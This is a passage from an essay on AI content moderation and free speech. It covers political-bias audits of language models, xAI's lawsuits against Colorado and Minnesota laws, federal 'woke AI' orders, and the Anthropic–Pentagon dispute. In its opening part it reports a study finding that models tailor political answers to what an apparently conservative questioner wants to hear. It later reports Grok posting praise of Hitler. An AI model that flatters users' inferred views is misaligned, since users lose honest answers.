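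The models' lean varied by subject. On whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most of the models' default answers pleased conservatives more, which is not what Andreessen would predict. The gap was also easy to close, since GPT scored 0.69 and 0.68 when the researchers told it to write a short paragraph for each side.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that all six models it examined leaned left on three tests, but their answers moved right when the researchers presented the person asking as a conservative Republican. The models that leaned furthest left by default moved the most. Part of the slant may therefore come from models tailoring their answers to what the questioner seems to want to hear.

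A slanted answer is different from a suppressed one, because slant can come from the training text or from the people who rated answers, without anyone deciding to silence a view. Slant still matters if hundreds of millions of people get their politics from the same few models, and companies have started to respond. Fortune (2025) described how Anthropic rewrote Claude's system prompt to discourage unsolicited political opinions and to have it describe opposing views in terms their supporters would accept. Anthropic was aiming for balance, using the same tool Musk used on Grok.

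None of this evidence involves the government. In December 2024, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee tried to show government involvement in a report called *Censorship's Next Frontier*. They argued that the Biden administration was using official guidance and research grants to push AI companies toward censorship in the name of fighting bias and misinformation. They treated pressure to reduce algorithmic discrimination as part of the same campaign, so, like Andreessen, they confused decisions with speech. In March 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, was still asking sixteen technology companies for records of pressure to censor, which suggests that the staff didn't yet have the proof they needed, such as a message in which an official told a company what its model must not output.

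The House Judiciary Committee has more evidence about social media. Its report *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) draws on subpoenaed company documents. It describes more than 100 closed-door meetings since at least 2020 and claims that the Commission successfully pressed platforms to change their moderation rules worldwide. The committee's majority has a political interest in that conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible. Ball and Hackemann expect the same to happen with AI, because a company may find it cheaper to apply the strictest country's rules to everyone than to maintain a separate model for each market.

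### The retreat of 2025

Moderation can shrink as well as grow. In 2025, Meta loosened its rules to let users say things about women, immigrants and transgender people that it had previously treated as hate speech. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes repeated layoffs at Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies, and policy reversals that some executives boasted about. Its writer, Casey Newton, had waited more than half a year for a leader in trust and safety to object publicly, and none had.

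In Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out* (2025), workers said that they feared harassment, that few companies were hiring, and that they didn't think speaking out would change anything. Some preferred to argue for users' safety inside their companies, so their public silence doesn't prove that they had no influence. But Andreessen had described "authoritarian hall monitors installed throughout our elite power structures", and people with that sort of power would probably have resisted more strongly.

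A defender could answer, with some justification, that moderation shrank only because people like Andreessen fought it. Newton attributes much of the change to years of pressure from conservatives, including Jordan's hearings, and to companies' wish to please President Trump. But if opponents can push the rules back, their growth depends on politics and is not inevitable. Some of the pressure also came from officials, this time telling companies to remove less, which is awkward for Andreessen. In July 2025 the White House applied similar pressure to AI with an order against "woke" models.

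Restrictions did keep growing in child safety, where new laws had trust and safety teams busy checking users' ages. Britain's law was supposed to keep children away from pornography and other harmful material, but Platformer linked to reports that websites were demanding selfies from people who wanted to read forums about cider. That is a small example of what Andreessen fears, and it came from a statute that a legislature passed in public.

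### What the Supreme Court left open

Two decisions of 2024 often come up in this dispute, and both settled less than people on either side tend to claim.

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts, mostly about COVID-19 and elections. Lower courts found that some officials had probably violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs had no standing to ask for an order against the officials. They hadn't shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removal of their posts, or that this was likely to happen again. The Court therefore did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

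A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the justices had ruled unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. The line between persuasion and coercion remains unclear, as Mark Zuckerberg's letter to Jordan that August shows. He wrote that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressured Meta over COVID-19 posts, but that Meta itself had decided to remove them.

*Moody v. NetChoice* concerned laws in Texas and Florida that limited how large platforms could moderate content. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered. A majority also explained that a platform makes protected expressive choices when it applies its own standards to something like Facebook's News Feed, and that a state can't override those choices to get a better balance of opinions. The Court didn't rule on chatbots. In a separate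 opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the protection would still apply if a company let an AI tool decide what counts as hateful.

If courts come to treat a chatbot's answers like a feed, Americans will have good protection against a government that dictates what models may say and almost none against a company that does so. Volokh's article argues that firm constitutional rights also make small restrictions safer, because people can accept a modest rule when they trust the courts to stop a drastic one. However, someone who dislikes how Google or xAI has trained its model could do little except use another one.

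### A slope in the other direction

Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt reply to Andreessen's manifesto, shares Andreessen's belief that innovation improves lives, and he calls some of the restrictions people want for AI and online speech ridiculous. He also accepts that work on trust and safety or ethics sometimes goes too far and that pushing back is reasonable. But his nuclear power analogy suggests that he expects carelessness to provoke the heaviest rules.

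The argument that too few limits lead to censorship is also a slippery slope argument, though its first step is inaction. Grok provides some evidence for it. In the same week, Grok produced posts praising Hitler and posts insulting Turkey's president, and a Turkish court ordered a block on some of its content. Turkey blocks a lot of content, so this may not have been much of a change, but it was a case of a state censoring a chatbot after a decision to loosen the chatbot's rules.

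Neither slope is inevitable, but together they make it hard to argue that having no limits is the safe choice for free speech. The part of Andreessen's argument that survives is that each improvement in controlling models makes it easier for whoever runs them to suppress something else. This is most dangerous where the rules are secret, users have few alternatives, or a government can dictate what is suppressed. That is a good reason to want published rules and to keep officials from influencing chatbots' political answers. The argument is weak against a rule on biased hiring software, because such a rule creates no filter that anyone could later use against speech.

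## What happened when the dispute reached law and policy

Colorado passed a law on biased algorithmic decisions in 2024. In April 2026 xAI, the company behind Grok, asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing mainly that it would force the company to change what Grok says. The lawsuit is the closest thing so far to a legal test of Andreessen's idea that measures against algorithmic bias are a kind of speech control.

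### What Colorado required

Senate Bill 24-205 applied to "high-risk" AI systems, defined as those that make a "consequential decision" about a Colorado resident or are a substantial factor in one, such as whether someone gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as any use of AI that "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. The word "impact" covers disparate impact, so a company could break the law without meaning to discriminate. The definition exempted systems used to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

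The law gave separate duties to developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them. If a hospital bought a program that ranks patients for extra care, the developer would have to take reasonable care to protect patients from foreseeable discrimination, and give the hospital documents on the program's training data and known risks. The developer would also have to publish a summary of how it manages those risks, and tell the attorney general within 90 days if it discovered that the program had probably discriminated. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that the hospital would need a risk management policy and a yearly assessment of the program's impact. The hospital would also have to tell patients when the program played a part in a decision about them. Employers, landlords and banks would have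 the same duties as the hospital. Only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

Governor Jared Polis signed the law "with reservations", objecting that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct while this one regulated results. His objection was only partly right, because federal employment law has covered disparate impact for decades. Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the law, called it "really problematic" in August 2025. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026.

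### xAI's case

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) treats building a model as an act of expression. A developer chooses the training text, decides which answers to reward and writes the system prompt. xAI compares these choices to the editorial judgments about social media feeds that the Supreme Court discussed in *Moody v. NetChoice*. It adds that Grok's answers are themselves speech, which users have a right to receive even if no human wrote them.

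The company argues that it could avoid disparate impact only by retraining or constraining Grok, so Colorado would in effect be rewriting its message. xAI also says that the law favors a viewpoint, because it forbids some unequal results but exempts others that promote diversity. If a court agreed, it would probably apply strict scrutiny, a test that few laws survive. The state would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

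xAI's central claim is that it would have to change Grok's message, but this claim is weaker than xAI suggests. xAI says in its complaint that every way of complying means altering the model's training data, internal workings or fine-tuning. But it also cites researchers who reduce bias by changing the instructions a model receives when it makes a decision. With that method, or the one Karvonen and Marks used, an employer could correct its screening tool without changing what Grok tells anyone else about affirmative action.

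xAI has a better point about who must do the correcting. It sells a general-purpose model to many businesses and doesn't control everything they do with it. If it is liable for their hiring decisions, it may find it safest to make Grok more cautious for everyone. The law was also very broad. It counted any content "used as a basis" for a consequential decision, which, xAI says, would include a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants' grades that a judge had asked an AI to prepare.

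Some of the complaint is less persuasive. xAI says that the law punishes "raw statistical imbalances", but the definition covered only *unlawful* treatment or impact, which excluded unequal results from a test that the job really requires. The complaint also describes a blogger who asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to get gas for a car. Every chatbot except Grok answered "walk", which xAI attributes to "some form of eco-bias". It seems more likely that they missed that the car had to be at the station.

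xAI's second speech claim is that having to disclose how it prevents algorithmic discrimination would force it to take sides in a debate about what discrimination is. It also says Colorado could test the models itself. But testing Grok wouldn't show how a particular bank had set it up to judge loan applications. xAI has made similar arguments against a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A federal judge there refused to block the law, and xAI appealed, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

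xAI's other claims don't depend on whether AI output is speech. It argues that Colorado was regulating business in other states, since the law could apply when a clinic elsewhere used Grok to treat a single Colorado resident. It says that terms such as "high-risk" and "historical discrimination" are too vague for a company to know what it must do. And it argues that the diversity exemption violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

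### The Justice Department joins in

On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was intervening on xAI's side, and one of its officials accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, this was the Trump administration's first move in court against a state AI law. The department's complaint relied only on equal protection and did not invoke the First Amendment.

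It argued that liability for unequal results compels discrimination, because a company that fears a lawsuit will adjust its system until the results look equal, and in hiring or admissions, giving a place to one person denies it to another. It also argued that the exemption for diversity allows companies to discriminate on purpose.

The temptation described in the first argument is real. An employer whose software falls below the four-fifths threshold could reach it by picking a few more people by race. But the employer could also drop a criterion unrelated to the job. The makers of the hospital program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied similarly reduced its bias without a racial quota. The exemption is harder to defend, because "expanding" a pool could mean advertising a job more widely or preferring some applicants because of their race, and the text doesn't clearly rule out the second.

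The law firm Barnes & Thornburg told its clients that the department's theory could reach far beyond Colorado and limit what states and even federal agencies may require. A court that accepted the theory could end this type of regulation without deciding whether correcting bias is censorship.

### Colorado retreats

Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, and Colorado has not given its answer in court. On 27 April, a magistrate judge ordered him not to investigate violations or enforce the law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

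The replacement, SB 26-189, came on 14 May and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). It repealed the 2024 law that banned algorithmic discrimination. In March, a working group convened by Polis had proposed removing the duty to mitigate such discrimination and narrowing what developers must disclose. Colorado kept the idea of regulating consequential decisions. The attorney general has proposed rules on those decisions and on chatbots, and held a hearing on them on 26 October. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) gives the background. Business groups told him that the rules might conflict with existing laws and left too little time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

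xAI's lawsuit is still open, although the law it attacks is gone. The company has 28 days after the state adopts final rules to request an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which runs to 16 November 2026, shows no request for an injunction, no answer from the state and no ruling on any of xAI's claims. So no court has decided whether Colorado's law compelled speech. Jena Griswold, who won the election for attorney general in November, will inherit the case.

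Colorado never enforced the 2024 law, so how it would have affected chatbots is unknown. Lawmakers abandoned the broad rule under pressure from industry, their own governor and the federal government, whereas Andreessen had said that such restrictions would inevitably grow.

### Minnesota's ban on undressing people

Minnesota's House File 1606 is much closer to a limit on expression, because it concerns pictures. The law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photo. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue. The bill passed the state Senate unanimously, and all but one member of the House supported it.

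The law responds to a serious harm. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* says that products such as Grok Imagine, xAI's image generator, produce a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material. In an earlier filing, the Attorney General mentions a woman who had criticized Musk and who sued after Grok users made fake images of her being prepared for sexual assault. xAI says that its terms forbid such images and that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against them. It has begun suing users it accuses of evading those protections.

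Most states have taken a narrower approach. Fortune (2026) explains that their laws typically penalize the people who make the images, while the federal Take It Down Act also requires websites to remove them. Texas holds site and app owners liable if they knew that the person pictured hadn't consented, or if they failed to remove the image promptly when told. Minnesota instead targeted the tool used to make the images.

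xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law is an overbroad restriction on speech because of its content. Mike Masnick largely agrees. In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), he points out that the law isn't limited to images made without consent, so it could cover someone who edits a photo of themselves and likes the result. He adds that Minnesota's Supreme Court had already explained, in a case about sharing intimate images, how to write a law that would survive strict scrutiny, and that the legislature ignored its advice. The ACLU of Minnesota, a civil liberties group, had supported an earlier version of the bill but turned against the final one for failing to balance free speech with remedies for victims.

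On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He also found that the balance of harms strongly favored the state. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that he didn't discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the First Amendment. xAI appealed the same day, and on 2 October the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold during the appeal, according to a Reuters report carried by MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Neither court has therefore explained its view of the speech claim.

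Andreessen could fairly cite Minnesota as a warning. Legislators wanted to stop one of the worst uses of AI, but wrote a rule that also applies to consenting adults. Careless drafting caused the problem, and there is no sign that activists widened a modest rule over time. Limiting the ban to images made without consent would resolve Masnick's main objection.

### Washington's idea of neutrality

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order cites the Gemini pictures as an example of what can go wrong. It also states that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but shouldn't buy ones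 that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology.

This case is reasonable but limited. Any customer may refuse a product that gives distorted answers, and a civil servant who uses a chatbot to summarize evidence needs an accurate summary. The order also lets companies meet some of its requirements by disclosing things like system prompts, which would help outsiders check for any kind of bias.

The order gives only one main example of ideological dogma, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), under which it includes the incorporation of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has a reason to make its model treat these ideas skeptically, whatever the evidence for them. It may also prefer to sell the public the same model rather than maintain two, which would give officials influence over what everyone's chatbot says. Proving that this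 had happened would take the same kind of evidence House Republicans sought against the Biden administration.

xAI's own complaint quotes a warning from *Moody* that few dangers to free expression are greater than letting government change private speech to achieve "its own conception of speech nirvana". The quotation applies to Washington as well as to Colorado, though buying a product gives a government more freedom than regulating one does.

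A second order, in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and called on Congress to set one "minimally burdensome" national standard. It singled out Colorado's law, which it said might force models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. In March 2026 the White House released a framework for national legislation, which warned that AI must not become a way for government "to dictate right and wrong-think".

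Correcting bias can reduce accuracy, but it can also improve it. Correcting the hospital program made its scores a better guide to who needed care, so a state that required such a correction would be requiring more accurate results.

In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* on a federal proposal against state laws that the administration considers ideological. The proposal again named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, even though the state had repealed it two months earlier.

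The administration has also fought an AI company over the limits it wanted on the use of its model. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused, and the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes two conflicting rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The California ruling protects what a company says about its product but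 doesn't settle whether the product's output is speech.

### Whether existing law is enough

Andreessen would deal with harmful uses of AI mainly by enforcing existing laws. xAI makes a similar argument about bias, listing federal and Colorado statutes on employment, housing and credit. But xAI describes them as laws against intentional discrimination, and the bias that researchers find in software is often unintentional.

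*Mobley v. Workday* shows that existing law can go further than that. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and every employer turned him down. One rejection reached him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let him pursue claims of disparate impact. She also accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software, so an old civil rights law may apply to software developers as well as employers. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies that its software discriminates, and these early rulings didn't decide whether it does.

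xAI also cites a lawsuit against SafeRent, whose software scores people who apply to rent homes. Tenants sued the company under the Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts law, without relying on an AI statute. In 2024 SafeRent settled without admitting wrongdoing, agreeing to pay more than $2.2 million and, for five years, to stop scoring applicants who used housing vouchers.

But a law only helps if someone enforces it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then decided to close its pending disparate-impact cases. The order couldn't repeal the statutes, so people like Mobley can still sue. They now have less help from the government, though, and it is hard for one rejected applicant to show that software treats a whole group worse. Andreessen's remedy was therefore more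 plausible in 2023 than in 2025.

Private lawsuits also depend on people finding out that software judged them. The timing of Mobley's rejection gave him a clue, but most applicants get an ordinary email the next week. A duty to tell them, like the one in Colorado's 2024 law, would make the older statutes easier to use. It would require employers to state a fact about their own hiring, a small burden on speech, and would not regulate the model's answers.
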